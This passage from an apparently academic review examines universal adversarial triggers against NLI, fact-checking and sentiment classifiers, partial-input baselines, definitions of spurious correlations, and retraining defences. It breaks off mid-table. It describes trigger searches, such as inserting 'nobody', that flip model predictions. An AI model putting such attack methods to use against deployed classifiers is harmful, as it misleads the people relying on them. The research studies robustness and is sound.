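They first ran the usual search for one-word triggers and took the three strongest for each direction of attack. Eight of these 18 words were negations, and "nothing" alone reduced the fact-checker's F1 on supported claims to 0.014. They then added a second model, which scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. For each candidate word, the new search adds two first-order estimates, one for the fact-checker's loss on the target label and one for a loss that grows as the altered claim becomes less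 similar in meaning to the original. The search therefore favors words that mislead the fact-checker while changing the claim's meaning little. Only one of its 18 strongest triggers was a negation.

The table gives the fact-checker's F1, averaged over the ten best triggers for each direction.

| Correct label → target label | No trigger | Usual search | Search that also keeps the meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
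| supported → refuted | 0.938 | 0.060 | 0.702 |
| supported → not enough information | 0.938 | 0.611 | 0.717 |
| refuted → supported | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.778 |
| refuted → not enough information | 0.846 | 0.715 | 0.779 |
| not enough information → refuted | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.780 |
| not enough information → supported | 0.817 | 0.793 | 0.821 |
| all directions | 0.866 | 0.602 | 0.763 |

The first row is equivalent to adding "nobody" to entailed pairs. In that row, the usual search lowered the model's score by 0.878 and the restricted search lowered it by 0.236, so nearly three-quarters of the damage disappeared. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the strongest triggers succeeded partly because they reversed the meaning of the claims. Some of the damage that disappeared may still have been genuine, because any extra restriction makes a search harder. The remaining loss of 0.236 is also substantial.

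However, a similarity model is a poor substitute for a human reader. This one was also a version of RoBERTa, so it may share some of the fact-checker's weaknesses. Its scores are rough, since identical sentences averaged 5.139 on a scale that ends at 5. Even with the restricted search, supported claims scored only 4.629 when the target was "refuted", so some of those triggers may have changed the meaning.

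The researchers also had GPT-2, an early text generator, write new claims. It received a piece of evidence and five trigger words, and had to use at least one of the words. People then labelled 312 of these claims, half of them built from the meaning-preserving triggers that the restricted search had found. They rated most as coherent, although the set includes "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region." The fact-checker's F1 was 0.534 on claims with ordinary triggers and 0.635 on claims with meaning-preserving ones, compared with 0.866 on FEVER's own claims.

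This test is fairer because the sentences are fluent and people checked them. But a fact-checker might do worse on any claim that GPT-2 writes. Only a set of GPT-2 claims generated without trigger words could show how much of the drop in performance the triggers caused.

### Fluent triggers

Song and colleagues tried to make the trigger sound natural. They used a generator, trained on a large body of ordinary text, that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search changed these numbers rather than editing the words directly. Over 1,000 steps, it moved the numbers in whichever direction raised the classifier's loss, but kept them within a fixed distance of the starting point because numbers too far away produce gibberish. The researchers repeated this from 256 starting points and picked the phrase with the best combination of low classifier accuracy and high probability under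 GPT-2.

The best example is "combined energy efficiency", which expresses no opinion about films. Putting it in front of negative reviews cut the classifier's accuracy from 82.57% to 19.96%. The most damaging of 256 random phrases from the same generator lowered accuracy only to 66.78%, so the search made a large difference. Fluent triggers found on the recurrent network also transferred to some extent to a BERT classifier, lowering its accuracy by 51 points on negative reviews and 14 points on positive ones.

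The researchers asked crowd workers how natural the triggers were. When workers compared two triggers without the surrounding text, they chose the new one as more natural 78% of the time, chose the older, word-by-word kind 11% of the time, and were unsure the rest of the time. They judged 44% of texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of texts with the older kind and 83% of unaltered texts. The study shows that fluent triggers are harder to spot, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question, because the workers weren't asked what label the altered texts deserved.

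For NLI, fluency may even make the problem worse, because readers are more likely to treat a readable trigger as part of what the sentence claims. The fluent triggers for entailed pairs included "he was jailed" and "a man stabbed his son", and each cut accuracy to below 0.1%. A caption about a woman buying food does not entail that anyone was jailed, so a model that stops answering "entailment" when the trigger is added is behaving correctly. For neutral pairs, one trigger was "there is no", which reads even more like a denial than "nobody".

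Sentiment triggers can go wrong in the same way. In a May 2026 preprint, Arockiaraj and colleagues set out to make "sensible" triggers for film reviews. They allowed only common sequences of word types, such as adverb, adjective and noun, and penalised phrases that GPT-2 rated as improbable. Wallace and colleagues and Song and colleagues had banned opinion words, but Arockiaraj and colleagues evidently did not. Their search returned "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. They report that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 91% to as low as 4%.

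A review that calls a film irredeemably disgusting garbage and then praises it has no obvious label, and a person might well call it negative.

The gradient search also improved little on random sampling. The most damaging randomly sampled trigger, "pointless sooooo lifeless", left 11.3% of positive reviews correctly classified, while the standard gradient search left 8.6% with "sucks lifeless lifeless". When the researchers combined random sampling with their filters for word type and fluency, they reached 9.0% with "next worthless misbegotten". All of these phrases contain strong negative opinions, and the classifier's response to them is mostly what one would want. The "garbage" trigger failed to flip some reviews, including "corny, schmaltzy and predictable, but still manages to be kind of heartwarming". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to give more weight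 to whatever follows a "but", which would be a reasonable way to read a review that opens with an insult.

### What half of the input can show

The second sceptical argument is that high hypothesis-only scores don't prove that full models also guess from the hypothesis. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) states that a successful baseline of this kind shows "that a cue exists, not that models use it".

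A dataset may also be full of artefacts even when a hypothesis-only model does badly on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by building datasets with trivial shortcuts. In one, they copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because it gets the same sentence with three conflicting labels, while a model that also gets the premise can read the answer from it.

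A premise-only model would expose that trick, so they also built a version that hides the label from both premise-only and hypothesis-only models. They put one of the code words A, C and E in each premise and one of B, D and F in each hypothesis. A with B means entailment, A with D means neutral, and A with F means contradiction. They arranged the pairings for C and E so that every code word appears equally often with every label. The label can therefore be determined from the two code words together, although neither half alone contains any information about it.

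Real data contains milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT model on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it scored 70.10%. When they added the last noun of the premise, the score rose to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors. One newly solved example has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single premise word "camera". The right label is contradiction, probably because children in captions who face a camera are usually smiling. A low hypothesis-only score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset such as SEA-NLI is clean.

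In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether models given the full input use the premise. They compare such a model to a student whose practice questions contain giveaways. The student can pass by using the giveaways when the rest of the question is missing, but may still learn to do the task properly when given the whole question.

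The researchers began with SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artefacts. One researcher then rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a lush green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which entails the hypothesis. The other researcher labelled the edited pairs without seeing the old label or the intended one. Agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

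The edits covered all six possible changes from one label to another, with 50 pairs for each. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI gave the new label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would keep its old answer and get nearly all of these wrong. The word-counting model, which saw both sentences, scored 16%. RoBERTa averaged 73%. It did best where the original hypothesis contradicted its premise, although giveaway words are strongest in contradictions. Srikanth and Rudinger also edited 300 examples from a related task, which asks whether a new fact makes a hypothesis more or less likely. RoBERTa got about 75% of those right.

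The result was weakest, at 42%, for hypotheses that changed from neutral to entailed. With only 50 pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from about 28% to 56%, but that is still clearly lower than the rest. The model may still treat the added details typical of neutral hypotheses as unconfirmed even after the premise confirms them.

Elazar and colleagues reached a more mixed conclusion with a larger and cruder test. They replaced each premise with one from a random example, which should make almost any hypothesis neutral, and counted how often a model changed its original answer of entailment or contradiction. On RTE, a small dataset that only asks whether the hypothesis is entailed, fine-tuned models changed their answers at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, the rate ranged from 46.9% to 81.8% depending on the model, so models trained on that dataset often kept an answer that the new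 premise did not support.

The researchers left out SNLI because its captions are too alike. When they checked 50 swapped pairs by hand, only 70% were neutral, since a random caption about a man can easily contradict a hypothesis about a person.

Their results for question answering support the sceptics more clearly. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 questions without the paragraphs did extremely well, yet models trained on both changed their answers at least 97.6% of the time when the question and paragraph no longer matched. High accuracy from part of the input is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on all of it doesn't use the rest.

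None of this rules out over-attention in the SNLI models. A model can use the premise in most ordinary examples, and one very strong word can still change its prediction. Srikanth and Rudinger edited 300 SNLI pairs, which probably contained very few of the words that make the best triggers, since even "nobody" is rare in SNLI.

### What a fair trigger test needs

To answer the objection about labels, people have to label the altered sentences. Srikanth and Rudinger's blind check is a good template if a "no sensible answer" option is added. As a control, experimenters should insert the same number of random words in the same position, and report results for both the typical random word and the worst of many. The insertion should be fluent, so that neither readers nor models have to interpret an ungrammatical sentence. Each trigger experiment so far lacks at least one of these safeguards.

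| Experiment | People checked the label | Random-word control | Fluent insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace and colleagues, SNLI | no | no | no |
| Verma and Agarwal | no | yes | no |
| Song and colleagues | no | yes | partly |
| Atanasova and colleagues, added words | no | no | no |
| Atanasova and colleagues, generated claims | yes | no | yes |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | no | yes | partly |

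A test of "nobody" could meet all three conditions by appending a clause that is true of any scene, such as "and nobody is taller than himself". The controls would be "and everybody is as tall as himself" and clauses built from random words. The first two clauses are odd things to write about a photo, but they are grammatical and neither can change the correct label. If the model switched its answer from entailment to contradiction after the "nobody" clause but not after the "everybody" clause, the word "nobody" would be the cause. If both clauses caused the same errors, the cause would be strange endings in general.

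## When a link between a word and a label counts as spurious

Researchers call a link between a word and a label spurious when a model ought not to rely on it, but they disagree about which links those are. Under the strictest definition, every link between a single word and a label is spurious. On the data view, the link between "nobody" and contradiction is a flaw in SNLI. But "nobody" does make many sentences false, and someone who saw only that word might reasonably lean towards contradiction.

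### The case for counting every link

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued in *Competency Problems* that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label by itself, because meaning comes from how words combine. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem. "Amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent speaker would not judge a film review by that word alone. If most reviews containing "amazing" are positive, a model that learns this pattern has learned how reviewers choose their words rather than how language works.

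Gardner and colleagues accept that a link between a word and a label helps with sorting reviews. They object to such a link in a dataset meant to test understanding, because a model can then score well without understanding the text.

For NLI with three equally common labels, the condition is $p(\text{label}\mid\text{word})=1/3$ for every word and every label. This is the null hypothesis of their test. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat p$ of those occurrences have a given label, then

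$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},\qquad p_0=\tfrac13.$$

The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so $z$ is the number of such deviations between the observed share and one third. If a word occurs in 100 hypotheses and 96 of them are contradictions, the share exceeds one third by 0.627. A typical chance deviation is 0.047, so $z$ is about 13.

| Hypotheses with the word | Share that are contradictions | z |
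| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 96% | 13.3 |
| 400 | 96% | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 132.9 |
| 100 | 40% | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 14.1 |

For a fixed share of a word's examples with a given label, $z$ grows with the square root of the word's frequency. A common word that slightly favors one label can therefore score higher than a rare word that almost always has one label. Unsmoothed PMI would rank the rare word higher.

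Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words in SNLI. Because so many tests would produce false positives by chance, they divided a 1% significance level by the number of words, which put the threshold at a $z$ of about 5. Many more words passed it than a search for high PMI would suggest. The two words with the highest $z$ for neutral were "for" and "to", and the highest for entailment was "there".

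### How small biases become artefacts

Gardner and colleagues explain where these links come from by imagining a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced pool. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. With two labels, a fraction $1/(2-r)$ of the word's occurrences then have the favoured label. They claim only that the result resembles the effect of human habits on a dataset, not that anyone writes this way.

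For three labels, the same reasoning gives $1/(3-2r)$ if the writer treats both disfavoured labels alike. Suppose the pool has 100 examples of a word with each label and $r$ is 0.1. The writer keeps 100 contradictions, 90 neutral examples and 90 entailments, so contradictions make up 35.7% instead of 33.3%. In a dataset with 100 occurrences of the word, $z$ would be about 0.5, too small to notice. With 10,000 occurrences it would be about 5, enough to count as an artefact. Collecting more data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it. For the word "nobody", Gardner and colleagues put $r$ close to 1.

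A high $z$ is strong evidence that a link exists, but the link itself may be weak. Far fewer words passed the test on a random 24% of SNLI's training data than on the full set, although the writers and their habits were the same.

Gardner and colleagues also checked whether models respond to the words that pass the test. They trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, on SNLI, then gave it a single word as one sentence and left the other empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This suggests that the links affect predictions, but one-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge. The top 50 words for contradiction may also include extreme cases such as "nobody",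 so the averages are weak evidence of how the model responds to mild ones such as "for".

### Informative words and invariant labels

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that the test mixes up two kinds of link. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews, "pizza" because the reviewers like it. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who ordinarily use "amazing" as criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

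He distinguishes informativeness from invariance. A word is informative if knowing that it is present changes the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a word if replacing that word, with everything else fixed, leaves the correct label unchanged. Counting words can establish that a word is informative, but establishing invariance requires a view about what causes the label.

Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show that neither property settles the other. Suppose 40% of reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. Then 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, so "pizza" is informative, yet swapping it for "sushi" in any one review leaves the sentiment alone. Now suppose that these four sentences are equally common:

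- The pizza was delicious. (positive)
- The pizza wasn't disappointing. (positive)
- The pizza was disappointing. (negative)
- The pizza wasn't delicious. (negative)

"Was", "wasn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each appear once with each label, so no single word predicts the label and the dataset passes Gardner and colleagues' test. Still, changing "was" to "wasn't", or "delicious" to "disappointing", reverses the right answer every time.

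On this account, a link is suspect when the word helps predict the label but changing the word would not change the label. Such links tend to fail on new data, since the popularity of pizza varies from place to place much more than the meaning of "delicious" does. Identifying them requires knowledge of the task. Gardner and colleagues use such knowledge themselves in a footnote about another task, deciding whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun before it. The pair "have" and "of" almost always gets the same answer, but they don't count this as an artefact because English grammar nearly determines the answer.

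The grammar also shows that perfect balance is fragile, because it requires reviewers to like both foods equally and to use a negation in exactly half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones. A real language would need vastly more such coincidences, so almost any word would fail the $z$-test in a large enough dataset, even if the dataset's writers had no bad habits.

### Why "not" and "amazing" may shift the odds

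Suppose that 80% of reviews containing "amazing" are positive. A model can reasonably start from an 80% chance that such a review is positive. But it relies too heavily on the word if the rest of the text can't change that estimate, as it should in "it's amazing that anyone paid to see this".

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, made this idea precise with two probabilities:

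- **Necessity.** Take examples that have both the word and the label. Necessity is the probability that the right label would change if another word that fits the context took the word's place.
- **Sufficiency.** Take examples that have neither the word nor the label. Sufficiency is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label.

They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency. The name of a film's director has low necessity and low sufficiency, and a model should ignore it. "Not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. In one of their examples, the premise is that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow". With "not" blanked out, a reader couldn't tell whether the hypothesis contradicts the premise. Necessity varies with context, though. If the premise is that a woman was happy and the hypothesis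 is that she angrily remarked "This will not work!", her anger contradicts the premise even without "not".

Joshi and colleagues give two reasons why a model might rely too heavily on a necessary word. The training data may tie the word too closely to one label, or the model may fail to learn how the word combines with others, as in a double negation. These reasons match the data view and the learner view, respectively, and a high $z$ doesn't distinguish between them.

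### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that it is neither feasible nor desirable to add, edit or remove examples until no word in a dataset predicts a label. Such balancing would be the remedy if every link between a word and a label were a fault.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's first example is a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Removing that shortcut would mean balancing pairs of words too. But if "not good" were positive half the time, no model could learn what "not" does. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. They leave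 open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove only the harmful links, and whether any procedure could find it.

Balancing is difficult even for single words. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting contradictions containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, creating a new artefact. Deleting every example that a hypothesis-only model classifies correctly would also discard real inferences, such as the inference from "dog" to "animal".

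Editing examples by hand is an alternative, and Gardner and colleagues worked out when it should help. Under strong independence assumptions, the edits can practically remove a bias only if they change the correct label about half the time for each word. In one set of edited yes/no questions, the median rate of label changes was 43%, and almost all words lost their detectable link to an answer. In a set of edited film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many linked words as the originals. Gardner and colleagues treat the rule as a guideline, because the assumptions can't hold exactly when people edit real text.

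A balanced dataset may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. Joshi and colleagues built training sets from MultiNLI in which word overlap between premise and hypothesis carried no information about the label. A RoBERTa model trained only on high-overlap pairs still did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailed pairs. When they did the same with an irrelevant cue, a double exclamation mark after the hypothesis, accuracy barely depended on whether it was present. Balancing removed the model's dependence on the irrelevant cue but not on word overlap, which interacts with the rest of the sentence.

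The argument against balancing rests on what readers take for granted. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they assume the question is about the present, unless the conversation is about 2019 or a television series. They also assume that someone who receives a gift is pleased. Schwartz and Stanovsky call these assumptions fallback meanings and argue that a model needs them because writers leave so much unsaid. They make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between professions and gender, which they want models to avoid.

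This defence works better for world knowledge than for SNLI's artefacts. Schwartz and Stanovsky include "cat" as a sign of contradiction among the fallback meanings that balancing removes, but readers don't need that meaning, and a model without it would perform no worse outside SNLI.

They recommend three existing ideas instead of ever stricter balancing. Datasets should contain more negation, sarcasm, humour and metaphor, so that models learn what can overturn a word's usual meaning. Models should be able to abstain or ask for more information. For tasks that models already do about as well as people, researchers should train them on a few examples or none. This exposes a model to fewer of the annotators' habits, although the pretraining text may contain unwanted links of its own.

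To illustrate the case for abstaining, they gave a RoBERTa sentiment model the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the model answered "positive" with 99.99% confidence. Three attribution methods all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They acknowledge that one sentence can't show how common the problem is, and they didn't test whether their recommendations would reduce it.

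### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use different definitions. *UNMASK* (2026) uses the statistical one, under which an attribute and a label are spuriously correlated whenever the attribute changes the label's probability. It separately examines which of these correlations a trained model relies on, so calling a correlation "spurious" no longer implies that the model has a fault.

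*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) uses a definition closer to Eisenstein's. It counts a pattern as spurious if the pattern accompanies correct answers but isn't needed for correctness. An example is an irrelevant date that appears in 90% of correct answers.

The strict definition also affects how people interpret hypothesis-only scores. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, a small ELECTRA model scored 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it. The paper attributes any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% to spurious correlations rather than inference. That conclusion doesn't follow if some words can legitimately make a label more or less likely. A model that sees both sentences may also reach the same correct answers by comparing them.

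*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) studies systems in which one network selects part of a text and another classifies that part. The selection can create a link between a pattern and a label even when the two are independent in the full dataset, so cleaning the data may not prevent spurious links.

### Verdicts on three triggers

The two criteria give different results for "nobody", "cats" and "joyously", all of which appeared among the SNLI triggers.

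| Word | Is it informative? | Is the right label invariant to it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | yes, of contradiction | no |
| cats | almost certainly, of contradiction | not always, but the link depends on the choice of photos |
| joyously | probably, of neutral | yes in contradictory pairs, no in entailed ones |

In Proebsting and Poliak's sample of SNLI, 93% of the 592 hypotheses with "nobody" were contradictions, which gives a $z$ of about 31, so Gardner's criterion counts the link as spurious. Eisenstein's doesn't, because changing "Nobody is in a pool" to "Somebody is in a pool" can turn a contradiction into an entailment. "Nobody" doesn't guarantee a contradiction, since a premise in which everyone is standing entails "Nobody is sitting", but SNLI's writers produced hardly any sentences of that kind. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation words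 go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text written under more natural conditions. If so, the writing task explains much of the link between "nobody" and contradiction, even though negation has a real effect on the label.

For "cats", Wallace and colleagues published ranks rather than counts, so $z$ can't be calculated. But the word's smoothed PMI with contradiction is in the 99.99th percentile, and a word that ranks so high after smoothing almost certainly passes the test. The link resembles the one between pizza and praise. It probably arose because the dataset had many photos of dogs, and a collection of cat photos might well reverse it. Strict invariance still fails. Given a premise about two dogs running, "Two dogs are running" is entailed, but "Two cats are running" is a contradiction. In Eisenstein's grammar the food never affects the sentiment, whereas in NLI almost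 any noun can matter once the premise is known. The case for calling the "cats" link spurious therefore rests on its instability, and on that ground both criteria support it.

"Joyously" is in the 99.78th percentile for neutral, so it probably passes the $z$-test too, though confirming this would require knowing its frequency. Like any added detail, it can make an entailed hypothesis neutral but leaves a contradictory one contradictory. The attack used "joyously" on contradictory pairs, where the model's reliance on the word is an error by both criteria.

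Human labels could settle most of the remaining questions. Joshi and colleagues propose estimating necessity by having a language model replace a word and asking people to label the altered examples. Researchers could estimate sufficiency by inserting the word into examples that lack it and having people relabel them. For "nobody", they could insert the word in natural positions and compare how often people's label changes to contradiction with how often the model's does. If the model's label changes more often, the difference would directly measure over-attention. For "cats", researchers could count labels in pairs based on photos of other animals, and for "joyously" they could report the results separately for each gold label.

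The choice of sentences would matter. Joshi and colleagues tested a large RoBERTa model on non-entailed pairs whose two sentences share most of their words. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MultiNLI but only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. HANS also uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, so the model's lower score there may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. Inserting the three words into ordinary SNLI hypotheses would reduce that problem, but people would have to read every altered pair.

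## Whether retraining removes the triggers

If models learned from SNLI to treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, training on different examples should weaken the link. Researchers have tried adding examples that contain the misleading words and giving less weight to examples that such words make easy. Both methods raise scores on tests that researchers already know about. It is much less clear whether either method leaves a model without triggers, because hardly anyone has searched for new triggers on a retrained model.

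### Inoculation by fine-tuning

When a model fails a test, the fault may lie in its training data or in the model itself. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell. They take a trained model and train it a little further on examples from the test it failed, which they call the challenge set. They then measure its accuracy on unseen examples from both the original dataset and the challenge set. Three results are possible:

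- **The model does well on both.** It could handle the challenge all along, and its training data lacked examples of that kind. The fault lies in the data.
- **Neither score changes.** The model can't adapt even after seeing examples, so the fault lies in the model.
- **The score on the original data falls.** The two datasets conflict in some way, perhaps because one has artefacts that the other lacks. This result says little about the model's abilities.

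Liu and colleagues retrained ESIM and Decomposable Attention on examples from tests that Naik and colleagues had built from MultiNLI in 2018. The test most like a trigger adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. After retraining on only 100 of these examples, ESIM regained over 90% of the accuracy it had lost, and it still did well on ordinary MultiNLI. Neither model regained much accuracy on the test with misspelled words.

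Retraining ESIM on 100 examples restored all the accuracy it had lost on a test of numerical reasoning, but substantially lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI. ESIM had probably learned a new artefact, since it is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this test. For instance, 35% of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral.

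The same suspicion applies to the success with "and false is not true". A model trained on 100 hypotheses that end in the same clause may just learn to skip that clause. Something similar probably happened with Jia and Liang's distractor sentences, where training on 400 examples restored over 60% of BiDAF's lost score. The distractor always came last, and Jia and Liang had already found that a model trained on such paragraphs learned to ignore the last sentence. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) addresses this concern about overfitting to the challenge set and proposes changes to the method for question answering.

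Less uniform changes seem harder to learn without losing accuracy elsewhere. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) applied inoculation to a RoBERTa model that judges hypotheses against tables of facts. After training on 100 to 300 examples with edited hypotheses, the model did better on edits that reversed the correct label but worse on the original test sets.

Inoculation is also an incomplete diagnosis, because it can show that a model is unable to learn something, whereas the learner view is mostly about what models tend to learn. Shah and colleagues trained networks that relied on a simple pattern and did not use complex ones, though the networks could learn the complex ones perfectly once the simple one was removed. By the inoculation test, that failure would count as a fault in the data. A model that recovers after retraining is therefore compatible with both views.

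### The ELECTRA study

Verma and Agarwal applied inoculation directly to triggers. They trained the small version of ELECTRA on SNLI for three epochs (full passes through the data), reaching 88.98% accuracy on the validation set. They then attacked it with one-word triggers found using ESIM. The words they list are closely tied to one label in SNLI. For example, every hypothesis containing "joyously" is labeled neutral.

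ELECTRA was retrained for one epoch on 6,000 SNLI training examples, with triggers placed in front of half the hypotheses. The table gives the percentage of validation examples it labelled correctly before and after retraining.

| Stage | Word added to the hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before retraining | none | 90.23 | 86.70 | 91.06 |
| before retraining | random word | 71.20 | 83.98 | 91.57 |
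| before retraining | trigger | 25.78 | 25.76 | 83.63 |
| after retraining | none | 88.92 | 84.81 | 91.16 |
| after retraining | trigger | 90.13 | 87.53 | 91.96 |

Before retraining, triggers lowered the model's accuracy on entailed pairs by 64 points. A random word lowered it by 19, so most of the drop came from the choice of word. Retraining removed the whole effect and lowered accuracy on unaltered pairs by less than two points. This is a clear case of faulty data on Liu and colleagues' reading, and Verma and Agarwal conclude that ELECTRA had unlearned spurious correlations.

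Verma and Agarwal describe a single set of triggers, which they used for both retraining and testing, and they report no new search for triggers on the retrained model. The result therefore shows only that ELECTRA stopped reacting to certain words at the start of a hypothesis. It may still react to other words, or to the same words elsewhere in the sentence. With 256 examples in each batch, one epoch is about 24 parameter updates, which seems very few for learning a better way to compare two sentences.

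It is also odd that the retrained model did slightly better with triggers than without them for all three labels. The gaps are only one to three points and may be chance, but they could also mean that retraining replaced one shortcut with another. The search aims each trigger at pairs with a particular gold label, so "nobody" goes in front of entailed hypotheses and "joyously" in front of contradictory ones. If the retraining examples kept this pairing, ELECTRA could have learned that an opening "nobody" signals entailment. Verma and Agarwal call the distribution of triggers uniform, but don't say whether each word appeared with all three labels. Putting "nobody" in front of contradictory hypotheses would settle this, because a model that had learned to link the word with entailment would start calling them entailed.

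It would also help to run a control that retrains ELECTRA on 3,000 examples with random opening words. If that protected the model just as well, the model would have learned to ignore any stray first word.

### A new search after every round

The sentiment experiment by Arockiaraj and colleagues avoids the main objection to the ELECTRA study because they searched for new triggers after each round of retraining. They attacked a film-review classifier with three-word triggers that made it label negative reviews as positive, added the new triggers to the training reviews and retrained the classifier. They repeated this cycle 100 times.

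| Training data in each round | Accuracy without triggers (%) | Accuracy under a new attack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no retraining | 82.47 | 3.04 |
| original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 78.74 | 32.94 |
| original reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 78.03 | 32.94 |
| only reviews with triggers | 83.88 | 48.83 |

According to the abstract, accuracy under attack rose from 12% to 48%, but the retraining experiment started from 3%, and the 12% figure matches a separate attack with fluency filters. After 100 rounds, the best classifier still misclassified more than half of the attacked reviews. It had regained about 58% of its lost accuracy, whereas ELECTRA regained all of its lost accuracy against triggers it had already seen. Progress was also slow, with accuracy under attack reaching only 11% to 23% in trial runs of 20 rounds.

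Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the original weakness was a dataset problem. I find that hard to accept on these numbers, because a half-closed gap is ambiguous by the logic of inoculation. The measurement could also overstate or understate the remaining weakness. Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable, because their search could return strong opinion words. They also measure accuracy only on reviews with the label under attack, so a classifier that had merely become more likely to answer "negative" would look more robust.

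Nobody seems to have run the same loop on SNLI, where it could help separate the data view from the learner view. Retraining on a few triggers leaves SNLI's other artefacts in place, so if the data view is right, a new search should find the next-strongest ones, such as "sleeping" or "tv". Researchers could look up the PMI of each round's triggers. If the attacks stayed strong after no high-PMI words were left, the dataset's word counts could no longer explain them, and the learner would be the more likely cause.

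### Discounting what a biased model already predicts

Adding triggers to the training data requires knowing which words to add. An alternative is to train a deliberately limited model first, for example on hypotheses alone, and then train the main model to learn what the limited one missed. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed this idea at about the same time. It is known as a product of experts, because training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label:

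$$\hat p(c)\;\propto\; p(c)\,b(c).$$

Here $p$ comes from the main model, $b$ from the limited model, and $c$ is a label. Training adjusts only the main model, so that the product $\hat p$ favours the gold label. At test time the researchers discard the limited model.

Suppose that, for an input containing "nobody", the limited model gives contradiction a probability of 0.96 and the other two labels 0.02 each, while the main model gives each label one third. The product then also gives contradiction 0.96. If the gold label is contradiction, the error is 0.04, compared with 0.67 if the main model were training alone, so this example does little to teach the main model the link between "nobody" and contradiction. If the gold label is entailment, the error is 0.98, and the main model must give entailment 48 times the probability of contradiction just to make the two labels equally likely in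 the product. Exceptions to the shortcut therefore affect the main model's training far more than examples that follow it.

However, SNLI has almost no examples where "nobody" breaks the usual pattern. A main model trained this way may avoid learning the shortcut, but it has few examples that teach how "nobody" changes a sentence's meaning. He et al. describe an extreme case in which the limited model predicts every example correctly and with complete certainty. The main model then learns nothing, and only new data can help.

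#### Tests with planted cues

Clark and colleagues tested the method on something very like a trigger. They put a "0", "1" or "2" at the start of every MultiNLI hypothesis and made it match the label 80% of the time. The limited model received only this symbol, and the main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM.

| Training method | Accuracy when the symbol is random (%) | Accuracy when the symbol still matches 80% of labels (%) |
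| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 69.36 | 86.49 |
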